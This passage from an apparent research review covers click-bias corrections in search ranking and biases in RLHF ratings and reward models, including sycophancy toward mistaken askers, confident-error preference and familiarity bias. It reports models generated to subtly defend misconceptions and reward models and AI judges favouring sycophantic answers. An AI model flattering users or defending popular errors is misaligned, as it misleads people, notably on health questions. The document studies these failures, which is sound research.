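Trust bias breaks the assumption that rank affects only whether people look. In 2019 Agarwal, Wang and colleagues, in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, extended the position-based model to include clicks that people make because they trust the ranking. Let $R$ be the probability that a user prefers the result. Someone who examines rank $k$ clicks a result they prefer with probability $\epsilon_k^+$, and one they don't prefer with probability $\epsilon_k^-$. The probability of a click is then

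$$P(\text{click}) = \theta_k \left[ \epsilon_k^+ R + \epsilon_k^- (1 - R) \right] = a_k R + b_k$$

with $a_k = \theta_k(\epsilon_k^+ - \epsilon_k^-)$ and $b_k = \theta_k \epsilon_k^-$. Mathematicians call a formula of this kind, a multiple plus a constant, affine. The constant $b_k$ is the click rate that even a result nobody prefers would get at rank $k$.

*When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) contains a proof that inverse propensity scoring cannot remove this bias. The reason is fairly simple. Multiplying the clicks at rank $k$ by a weight $w_k$ gives $w_k a_k R + w_k b_k$. To compare pages from different ranks fairly, both $w_k a_k$ and $w_k b_k$ would have to be the same at every rank, which is possible only if the ratio of $b_k$ to $a_k$ is the same everywhere. Under trust bias that ratio is larger near the top, where people click more results they don't prefer. The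 affine correction therefore subtracts the constant before dividing:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{C - b_k}{a_k}$$

Suppose that, in the two-page example, users prefer the wrong page with probability 0.30 and the correct page with probability 0.35. When they look at a result they prefer, they always click it. When they look at one they don't prefer, they click it 20% of the time at rank 1 and 5% of the time at rank 2. The wrong page, at rank 1, then gets 440 clicks per 1,000 searches, and the correct page, at rank 2, gets 153. Dividing by the examination probabilities gives 440 and about 383, so the wrong page still leads. The affine correction gives $(0.44 - 0.20)/0.80 = 0.30$ for the wrong page and $(0.153 - 0.02)/0.38 = 0.35$ for the correct one, which restores the correct order.

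Vardasbi, de Rijke and Markov (2021), in *Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, show that this correction too stays biased if the estimates of $a_k$ and $b_k$ are wrong, however many clicks the engine collects. Estimating them is also circular, because working out the bias requires knowing which results people prefer, which in turn requires knowing the bias.

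### When people believe the wrong page

In the examples so far, people who looked at both pages slightly preferred the correct one. The next example again leaves out trust bias, but assumes that many searchers believe antibiotics cure colds. The wrong page looks right to them, so its attractiveness rises to 0.40 and the correct page's falls to 0.20.

| | Examination probability | Attractiveness | Clicks per 1,000 searches | Corrected clicks |
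|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong page, rank 1 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 400 | 400 |
| Correct page, rank 2 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 80 | 200 |

The correction reduces the wrong page's lead from 5:1 to 2:1, but the page still ranks first. The correction works as intended, because people who look at both pages find the wrong one twice as attractive. The model uses a single number for a page's appeal, which includes the appeal of hearing what one already believes. An affine correction wouldn't help, since it estimates the probability that people prefer a page, whatever their reasons.

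Correcting for position can make the ranking worse. Suppose the engine had started with the correct page at rank 1 and the wrong page at rank 2. Per 1,000 searches, the correct page would get 200 clicks and the wrong one 160, so an engine using raw clicks would keep them in that order. The correction raises the 160 to 400, which moves the wrong page to the top. With these examination probabilities, an engine using raw clicks keeps the top page in place unless the one below is more than 2.5 times as attractive. Correcting for position removes that advantage, which improves the ranking when people prefer the better page but worsens it when they prefer a popular error.

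There is some evidence that belief is part of attractiveness. After adjusting for rank, participants in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' study rated the accurate results they had clicked 0.69 points more trustworthy than the accurate results they hadn't. They rated the results after clicking, so some may have been justifying their choice. White's finding that people preferred yes results also supports a role for belief, at least where yes was also the popular belief.

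Researchers generally build these corrections to measure what users prefer, so the corrections aren't failing at their intended task. Oosterhuis (2020), in *Learning from User Interactions with Rankings*, says that users have the best experience when the items they prefer most are at the top, and criticizes expert ratings because they often disagree with users' preferences. That criticism is fair for ratings of films or products, but in medicine such a disagreement may reveal an error that the engine should avoid. Finding that error requires evidence other than clicks, such as physicians' answers.

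### Tests on simulated and real clicks

Much of the evidence that these corrections work comes from simulations. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* reports tests on simulated clicks, and Vardasbi and colleagues also used partly artificial data. Researchers start with pages whose relevance they know, generate clicks with chosen amounts of position and trust bias, and check whether a correction recovers the right ranking. This is a good way to find mistakes in a method. But apart from the biases that researchers add, the simulated users prefer the pages labelled relevant, so the tests can't show how a correction handles a popular misconception unless someone adds one.

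Simulations can at least show what happens when the click model is wrong. Vardasbi and colleagues generated clicks from models in which a user's attention depends on what they have already seen or clicked, then corrected the clicks as though attention depended only on rank. This mismatch made the rankings worse, but less so with the new method they proposed than with the affine correction.

Some tests on real searches have been encouraging. Gollapudi and Panigrahy's model predicted clicks in a commercial search engine's logs better than two established models did. Oosterhuis cites results from Agarwal and colleagues suggesting that the model with trust bias describes users more accurately than the one without it. Oosterhuis also mentions two newer methods that have promising real-world results but lack strong theoretical guarantees.

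A model that predicts clicks well may not produce accurate rankings. In the example with the popular misconception, a model that predicted every click rate perfectly would still rank the wrong page first. A useful test for health questions would count the errors near the top of the results before and after the correction.

### Shuffling the answers that raters compare

Position can also affect people who compare two AI answers, for instance if they tend to choose the one they read first. Developers can deal with this more easily than search companies can, because they can randomise which answer comes first without making the chatbot worse for its users.

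In the Bradley–Terry model, randomising the order of two answers stops the order from changing which one wins overall. Let $d$ be answer A's score minus answer B's, and suppose coming first adds $c$ to an answer's score. The probability of choosing A is then $\sigma(d + c)$ when A comes first and $\sigma(d - c)$ when B does. If each order is equally common, A wins more than half of all comparisons exactly when $d$ is positive.

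Suppose A is the false claim that antibiotics cure colds, B is the correct answer, and 60% of raters would choose A if order had no effect. With a strong order effect of $c = 1$, about 80% choose A when it comes first and 36% when it comes second. Randomising the order stops it from deciding the result, but A is still chosen 58% of the time on average, because the raters who believe it choose it in either position. A reward model trained on these choices would give A the higher score, just as the corrected clicks kept the wrong page on top.

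Raters see whole answers before they choose, so they can read a correct answer's explanation of why antibiotics don't work on viruses. Click data can't show how often such an explanation changes a rater's mind, so measuring that would take experiments on ratings.

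## Plausible errors in human ratings and reward models

Raters are most likely to choose a correct answer over a popular mistake when they see both answers in full. Whether that is enough depends on what raters notice and reward, and on what a reward model learns from their choices.

A rater might prefer a wrong answer because it sounds confident, looks well organised, agrees with the asker, or repeats a common false belief. Only the last of these reasons matches the pattern in health search, but most experiments on ratings have measured style and agreement.

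### What raters reward in ordinary comparisons

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined which features of an answer predict that people will choose it. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI developer Anthropic in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. For each pair, OpenAI's GPT-4 judged which answer had more of each of 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the asker's views. The researchers then fitted the model

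$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Bigr)$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, $-1$ if answer B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much raters reward the feature. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the score gap built from features that a reader can see. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices outside its training data, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

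With the other features equal, no single feature raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to more than about 56%, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.24. Agreement with the asker was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won, although an authoritative tone was sometimes a better one. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, so an answer that corrected a mistaken asker would gain from being true but lose from disagreeing. The weight on truthfulness is uncertain, because an error plausible enough for GPT-4 to miss would have counted as true.

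Newer evidence suggests that raters weakly prefer answers that agree with the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) note that a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. They used an AI grader to place answers from three datasets on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, then checked whether people had preferred the more agreeable answer. The last column of the table excludes ties.

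| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The 59% for HH-RLHF fits well with Sharma and colleagues' estimate, which is slightly lower because it holds other features equal.

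Raters often favoured agreement most when the asker's claim was valid. For valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 14.5 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. For factual claims on which experts or evidence disagree, the margins were 9.8, 7.8 and 1.1 points. But Chatbot Arena's users also favoured agreement by 23.4 points for unjustified moral or interpersonal claims, whereas Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge.

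A reward model could learn to reward sycophancy even from reasonable ratings. If askers are usually right, it may learn that agreement earns a high score and apply that rule when an asker is wrong. Such sycophancy can't favour a popular error when the asker gives no opinion.

### Errors that raters miss

Raters can't penalise an error they don't notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, and another group to rate the texts' overall quality from 1 to 5. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

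The analysis counted only the factual errors that crowdworkers had marked, so this result doesn't necessarily show that people care little about facts. An error that both groups overlooked couldn't affect the result, and a second experiment suggests that they overlooked many. Hosking and colleagues told language models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, then checked a subset of the texts themselves. The table shows the share of texts in which the crowdworkers and the researchers each found factual errors, excluding refusals.

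| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious texts, but at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in authoritative texts. They found fewer errors in the authoritative texts even though those texts contained more. The instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so they could have looked up the right answers. Some may have skipped this because checking takes time and the job paid 60 pence for each pair of texts.

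When Hosking and colleagues slipped in a text that answered a different prompt, crowdworkers scored it below the text it was paired with more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked these misplaced texts as less factual, even though answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a text false. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression first and let it influence their judgement of the facts.

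Confident texts also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Raters may have rewarded confidence, or they may have perceived confidence in texts that were good for other reasons. Either way, this is a stylistic bias. Few readers have prior beliefs about the details in a product description, so the errors they missed were probably obscure. An equally confident correct text would have benefited just as much.

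Laypeople seem to be less discriminating than doctors when they judge medical answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople, whose average age was about 25, rated chatbots' replies to the kind of questions patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots and rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness. The laypeople rated all the chatbots favourably and about equally. They tended to find ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when physicians rated those replies more accurate, but they tended to trust Gemini's more accurate replies more. These correlations could easily be due to chance because there were only ten lay raters.

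If laypeople find every answer about equally good, they will split almost evenly when they have to choose on accuracy alone. The score gap will then be close to zero, so small differences in tone or layout can decide which answer wins. A direct comparison may help them, though, because when two answers contradict each other, they can see that at least one is wrong.

Other evidence is more favourable to lay judgement. In *But it sounded confident*, an experiment on medical advice from chatbots, people generally trusted accurate advice and often recognised inaccurate advice as wrong. Accuracy affected their trust more than anything else the experiment varied, and tone had little effect. However, participants tended to find the chatbot confident even when its wording was tentative. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people respond to advice that sounds unsure to them,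 and it doesn't contradict Hosking and colleagues' result about tone.

*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* cites an MIT study in which patients often trusted AI recommendations more than clinicians', even when the AI was wrong. Such trust is dangerous for patients, but it matters less for RLHF, where raters compare two AI answers and trust in AI can't favour either.

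Hiring physicians as raters would reduce these problems but not remove them. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians agreed an average of 84% of the time on whether an AI's answer was correct. Their mean kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.61. White's two physicians failed to agree on about a third of their questions. Some apparent rater error on medical answers may therefore be real disagreement among experts.

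### Correcting a common misconception

Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the antibiotics example. They collected 266 misconceptions, roughly half from an existing test of truthfulness and a podcast about health fads. GPT-4 proposed the rest, and one of the researchers checked them. Many concern health, such as the beliefs that going out with wet hair causes colds, juice fasts detoxify the body and sugar makes children hyperactive. The researchers warn that a few of the statements may turn out to be true.

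In each test, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. A version of Claude wrote one paragraph that corrected the user and another that defended the mistake. The defence had unusual advantages, because its prompt called for subtle deception and the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They describe no such selection for the corrections. Five crowdworkers then compared each pair without looking anything up, for a total of 1,330 comparisons.

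The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. This is a fairly good result, given that they couldn't check the facts and were reading paragraphs designed to deceive them. An ordinary chatbot's mistake would rarely be so persuasive.

The measure of difficulty doesn't support reading the decline on harder misconceptions as an effect of popularity. The researchers ranked the misconceptions by the probability that Claude 2, a language model, gave to each one being true, which they used as a rough stand-in for how likely people are to believe it. The hardest group includes the popular belief that moderate wine drinking is good for you, but also the claim that the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational, on which few people have an opinion. Raters may have done worse on the harder misconceptions because they had no idea which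 paragraph was right.

The experiment also can't show for which misconceptions most people would choose the error, and those are the ones that matter for training. If 60% of all potential raters would choose the correction, most of a random group of five would still choose the error 32% of the time. The averages show that raters usually chose the correction, but they could have chosen the error for some popular misconceptions.

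Because the asker always voices the misconception, the results can't separate a preference for answers that agree with the asker from the rater's own beliefs. If the asker stated no opinion, that preference could not affect the ratings. Asking raters beforehand what they believed would help to separate persuasion from prior belief, although people who have declared a belief may be reluctant to abandon it, as in White and Horvitz's search experiments.

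### How stable the choices are

Some ratings may not reflect a firm judgement. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare pairs of AI answers and then justify each choice on a separate page. On four trials per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. Psychologists call this choice blindness. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

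Poor memory may explain part of this. The justification page showed one answer without its original label, and failing to recognise an unfamiliar paragraph doesn't prove that the original choice was arbitrary. Some participants gave reasons that fitted the answer they had actually chosen. Wu's more direct evidence of unreliable ratings is that participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time.

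Random mistakes of this kind weaken the reward model's preference without reversing it. If 75% of raters prefer the correct answer, the score gap in its favour is 1.10. If one vote in five is randomly switched to the other answer, the majority shrinks to 65% and the gap to 0.62. The gap disappears only when half the votes are switched, so a popular error can win only if the mistakes favour it.

Weaker preferences can still do indirect harm. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly reversing some labels. Reversing about 16% of labels halved the average score gap for a small model, and reversing about 33% did so for a larger one. Reversing 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who monitored accuracy would probably not notice. When the labels were pure noise, the scores followed answer length more closely. If raters can't tell which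 medical answer is right, the reward model may likewise rely on superficial features.

The mistakes also do more damage where the choice is close. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward model's preferences, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left them mostly intact. A medical error that a layperson can't spot produces this kind of close choice. Letting raters say "don't know" might help. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding this option to surveys dramatically changes the distribution of answers.

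### What a preference model did with the same misconceptions

The training data for a reward model seldom includes many comparisons about any one misconception, so the model has to generalise from comparisons on other subjects and from what its underlying language model learned from text. Its scores could therefore be more accurate than the raters' judgements, or could reflect the raters' habits on subjects where those habits are misleading.

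Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model, which they call a preference model, that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It had learned helpfulness from human choices and harmlessness from AI judgements. The model scored a persuasive defence of a misconception above a bare denial, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. That comparison is unfair because a bare denial tells the asker very little. Truthful answers that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the defence, but for the hardest group of misconceptions, the defence still scored higher 45% of the time.

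The researchers then told a language model to defend each misconception, drew 4,096 answers and kept the one that the preference model scored highest, a method called best-of-N. Some of the answers corrected the asker despite the instructions. Across all the misconceptions, choosing by score was more likely to give a truthful answer than choosing at random, so the preference model favoured truthful answers on average.

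The preference model did much worse on the hardest group of misconceptions, where the answer it selected supported the misconception about 75% of the time. An ideal selector, which took a truthful answer whenever there was one, would have supported the misconception only about 25% of the time. So a truthful answer was available for about 75% of these misconceptions, and the preference model failed to select one in about two out of three of those cases.

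Missing knowledge only partly explained the preference model's errors. When the researchers put a request for strict factual accuracy at the start of the conversation being scored, the same model selected truthful answers more often. Its ordinary scores had evidently made too little use of the information it had.

On more ordinary prompts, using a 2023 preference model to choose the best of up to 32 answers reduced both agreement with a wrong answer and repetition of an asker's mistakes. These results show that selection by human approval can favor true answers as well as false ones.

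### Biases that reward models exaggerate

A reward model can also acquire preferences that people don't share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for them by changing one feature of an answer at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites keeps any general effect of rewriting from being mistaken for an effect of the feature.

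The researchers tested four reward models on 100 pairs of answers for each feature, and compared each model's preference with the majority choice of three people. They called a model miscalibrated on a pair if the two differed. On average, the models were miscalibrated on 39.4% of pairs. For vagueness and jargon the rate was above 50%, so the models matched people's choices less often than chance would.

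The reward models gave the higher score to the answer formatted as a list 89.5% of the time, but this figure overstates their bias because people liked the lists too. The models disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs, the lowest rate for any of the five features.

In the training data, when only one answer contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model that learned this preference exactly would give lists a score advantage of 0.64. If two answers were otherwise equal, it would score the list higher every time, because even a small advantage counts as a win. The models' higher rate of 89.5% therefore doesn't prove that they exaggerated how much people like lists.

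Jargon is a clearer case of a reward model learning the wrong lesson. Annotators chose the answer with more jargon 54.4% of the time in the training data, but people liked jargon less when the researchers isolated it. In ordinary data, technical terms may often appear in answers that are better for other reasons, and a reward model can learn to reward the terms themselves. Across the five features, people slightly tended to prefer answers with less of a feature (an average correlation of $-0.12$), while reward models tended to score answers with more of it higher ($+0.36$).

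The reward models favoured the sycophantic answer about as often as people did, though not always on the same pairs. When GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted as judges, they chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing human raters with AI judges could therefore increase this bias.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with extra training examples. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, added it to the answer that people had rejected, and trained the models to keep scoring that answer lower. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, because the models hadn't overvalued those features and the retraining made them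 penalize them too heavily. Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed.

All these figures measure agreement with people, not accuracy. Reducing miscalibration helps against jargon and vagueness, but it can't protect against mistakes the raters themselves make.

### Known answers and the biases that remain in 2026

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, mostly from tests of knowledge and reasoning. Knowing the answers let them distinguish a harmless preference for a style from one that leads a model to score a wrong answer above a correct one.

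The reward models penalised expressions of doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before a correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%, because a plainly stated wrong answer then often scored higher. When both answers were wrong, every model favoured the one stated without doubt.

This style bias could matter in medicine, where honest answers often have to express doubt. For example, the Cochrane reviews that Hashavit and colleagues used were often inconclusive. A reward model that gives uncertain answers lower scores could favour a firm claim that a treatment works even when the evidence is inconclusive, and hopeful patients may also believe that claim. However, these tests covered only speakers' doubt about their own answers, which differs from doubt about the evidence.

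Attempts to remove a bias from reward models sometimes created the opposite bias. An older reward model tended to favour long answers. Developers tried to remove that preference from several newer models, but these penalised long answers so heavily that a shorter wrong solution to a maths problem could score higher than a longer correct one. A detailed explanation of why antibiotics don't work against colds might therefore score lower because of its length.

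Agreement with the asker was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues used only questions for which a reward model scored the right answer highest when the asker gave no opinion. They then had the asker suggest an answer and measured how often the model favoured it.

| Reward model | Favoured the asker's wrong answer | Favoured the asker's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
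| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

In almost a quarter of cases, even the best of these models abandoned an answer it had scored correctly. The researchers could reduce the penalty for doubt by removing a single pattern from a model's internal activity. The same technique didn't work for agreement, because it also made the models less likely to agree with a user who was right.

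A model that favors a popular misconception would score the wrong answer highest even before the asker suggests anything. Fein and colleagues excluded every question that a model got wrong at that stage, which made sense for studying sycophancy but removed any cases of belief bias.

### How accurate reward models are on facts

RewardBench 2, a widely used test of reward models, includes 475 factual prompts, mostly from real conversations. Each has one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so guessing would score 25%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best model on these prompts, LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, scored 87.2%. Skywork-Llama-8B, which had the highest score across the whole test, reached 84.6% on them. General-purpose language models acting as judges varied more, from 67.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 82.7% for Claude Opus 4. Skywork-Llama-8B still led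 the overall ranking when Fein and colleagues published their study in 2026.

A score of 85% is better than it may sound, because the right answer has to outscore three wrong ones at once. On each of the 15% of prompts the model fails, it ranks between one and three wrong answers above the right one, so it gets between 85% and 95% of the individual comparisons right. Yet the same Skywork model favored a mistaken asker's answer on 31% of the questions it could otherwise answer, so high accuracy on neutral prompts doesn't guarantee accuracy in conversation.

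The answer key also has some mistakes. Malik and colleagues had two language models label every answer as accurate or inaccurate, kept the labels they agreed on, and spot-checked the results. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined 20 suspicious factual items and judged about half to be mislabelled. For example, one prompt asked for a description of a frozen Venus, and the answer marked correct was an objection that Venus isn't frozen. Ten bad items would be only about 2% of the factual prompts, so they explain little of the shortfall unless the audit missed many more.

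Reward models score much lower on some other tests. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares them on PPE Correctness, which uses problems with checkable answers, and on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs. Three older models (internlm2-7b-reward, Eurus-RM-7b and Starling-RM-34B) scored between 60.0% and 60.4% on PPE Correctness and between 58.4% and 63.8% on JudgeBench, where guessing would get about half right. They also scored between 45.5% and 58.1% overall on RewardBench 2, far below the current leaders, so their results are better evidence of how reward models have improved than of how well the best ones perform today.

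None of these tests sorts wrong answers by how many people believe them. Malik and colleagues created some of the errors in RewardBench 2 by telling a language model to make subtle factual mistakes. Such an error, like a slightly wrong date, is unlikely to be a common belief. Popular errors might be harder for a reward model to reject, because web text repeats them, or easier, because web text also debunks them.

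In some reward models, a common belief such as a stereotype can outweigh plain evidence. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) tested seven reward models on questions in which a stereotype can conflict with stated facts. In one example, a Christian man and a Muslim man flee from an explosion, and the Christian man confesses. The question is who probably planted the bomb. Some models leaned towards stereotyped answers, while others mostly chose correctly. Raters may not have caused this bias, since the underlying language models had already learned from text full of stereotypes.

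Yang also compared the models' scores with American opinion surveys. The scores most closely matched the views of people from the South and people with less formal education. But most survey questions about politics and personal relationships have no correct answer, so closely matching any group's views is not the kind of error that matters for medicine.

A direct test of belief bias would begin with a survey of how many people hold each medical misconception. Raters would then compare a right and a wrong answer, matched in length and tone, to a neutral question. A reward model trained on their choices would score answers to further questions. The questions on which White's physicians agreed would be a good place to start.

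## Raters' preference for familiar wording

A rater who can't tell which of two medical answers is right may find one easier to read. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before, and that text seems truer and better when it is easy to process. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that these habits produce typicality bias, a preference for familiar wording, in the ratings used for RLHF. This bias is closer to popularity bias than a preference for lists or a confident tone is, because the wording raters find familiar is wording that many people have already used.

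### Measuring familiarity

Nobody can count how often a rater has met each phrase in an answer, so Zhang and colleagues used a language model as a stand-in. Having learned from a vast amount of text, a base model gives high probability to phrases that people often write and low probability to odd ones. Zhang and colleagues assume that the score raters implicitly give an answer is

$$r(x,y) = u(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

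$u$ is the answer's true utility, meaning how well it does the task, and $\alpha$ is the weight raters put on familiarity. If $\alpha$ is zero, raters' preferences depend only on $u$. The paper's version also has a noise term, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two answers.

The estimates of $\alpha$ come from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. The analysis used 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, were used to calculate each answer's average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word). A Bradley–Terry regression found that the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07.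 When one answer is more probable than the other by one standard deviation, the fitted model gives it about a 59% chance of the higher rating.

Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for differences in correctness gave slightly lower estimates, 0.46 and 0.49. Zhang and colleagues also checked four more preference datasets with five other base models, which gave the preferred answer the higher probability 54% to 62% of the time. This evidence is weaker because most of those datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so the preferred answers may have been more probable because they were more accurate. In addition, GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of the four datasets.

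Even the HelpSteer estimate may reflect more than familiarity, because predictable text is often better. Nik Khah and Bahreini found this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) when they tried to produce short stories that differed only in predictability. They made a language model choose less probable words by raising its temperature, a setting that controls randomness. They then rated the coherence of four of these stories and the four ordinary stories paired with them, without knowing which were which. The less predictable stories scored 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5, while the ordinary ones all scored 5. One of the less predictable stories described a river on a map and then asked why the map didn't show it. HelpSteer's raters may likewise have marked down some unpredictable answers for being muddled.

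The correctness ratings are another problem, because they are also human judgements. If fluent wording makes a claim seem truer, familiar answers would have received higher correctness ratings too, and matching on those ratings would hide part of the bias. Raters who believed a popular error could also have given it the same correctness rating as the true answer.

### How training sharpens the preference

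Putting the assumed score into the exact solution for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{u(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}{\beta}\right)$$

The exponential of $(\alpha/\beta)\ln \pi_{\text{base}}$ is $\pi_{\text{base}}$ raised to the power $\alpha/\beta$, so the two factors combine:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{u(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

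When two answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for both, so only the power affects their relative probabilities. Suppose the base model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, so the exponent is 2. Squaring gives 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 0.69 and 0.31. A larger $\alpha$ or a smaller $\beta$ widens the gap.

Zhang and colleagues offer raters' preference for familiar wording as one cause of mode collapse, the tendency of trained chatbots to repeat a few stock answers. In one of their examples, a chatbot was asked five times for a joke about cars and told the same one each time. When asked for five jokes along with their probabilities, it gave five different ones. Across poems, stories and jokes, this kind of prompt made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a simple request did, so the model could still produce less typical answers.

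*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tests something close to the familiarity term alone. He, Zuo and colleagues trained a small model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, and the only reward was the average log-probability the model gave its own answer. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the other 22 cases, training made the model more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong, so rewarding the usual answer works as long as that answer is right. When they used a similar reward on thousands of problems, accuracy at first rose as much as it did when the reward was based on the correct answers, then fell.

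The measured $\alpha$ can't go directly into the sharpening formula, though. Zhang and colleagues fitted it to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is 100 times as large for a 100-token answer. If two such answers differ by 0.1 per token and $\alpha = 0.57$, the per-token figure gives the more familiar answer a score advantage of 0.057 and a 51% chance of being preferred. The whole-answer figure gives it an advantage of 5.7 and an implausible 99.7% chance.

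If raters respond to the average, the exponent for answers of equal length $T$ is $1 + \alpha/(\beta T)$. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $T = 100$ tokens, that is 1.057 instead of 6.7. Two equally good answers with base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would end up at 0.61 and 0.39 instead of 0.94 and 0.06. The bias would still favour the familiar answer, but it would be far too weak to explain why a chatbot gives the same long answer every time.

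### When familiarity would beat truth

Because Zhang and colleagues matched the pairs on correctness, their main result shows familiarity breaking ties. It doesn't show familiar errors beating correct answers. The assumed score does tell us when that would happen. Let W be a familiar mistake and C the correct answer. The mistake gets the higher score when

$$\alpha \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(W)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(C)} > u(C) - u(W)$$

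The left side is the mistake's bonus for familiarity, and the right side is the correct answer's advantage in utility. In a tied pair the right side is zero, so any positive $\alpha$ is enough. Otherwise the result depends on how clearly raters can see that C is better.

Suppose the base model gives a short wrong answer 75% of the time and the correct one 25%. Take $\alpha = 0.5$ for whole answers, a value chosen only for illustration. The wrong answer then gets a bonus of $0.5 \times \ln 3$, or about 0.55, over the correct one.

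| Raters who would choose the correct answer if wording had no effect | Correct answer's advantage in utility | Higher score | Share of mistakes after training with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | the mistake | 93% |
| 75% | 1.10 | the correct answer | 1% |

The break-even point is about 63%. If a larger share of raters would choose the correct answer on its merits, training makes the mistake rarer, even though the mistake is more familiar. If the base model already gives the correct answer more often, the familiarity bonus goes to the correct answer instead.

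It is still unknown how often raters prefer a familiar-sounding answer to a more correct one. The regression on all the HelpSteer pairs could help, because dividing its weight on correctness by its weight on familiarity would show how much extra familiarity offsets a one-point drop in correctness. Even then, the correctness scores would be raters' own opinions, which may be wrong.

### Familiar wording is not popular belief

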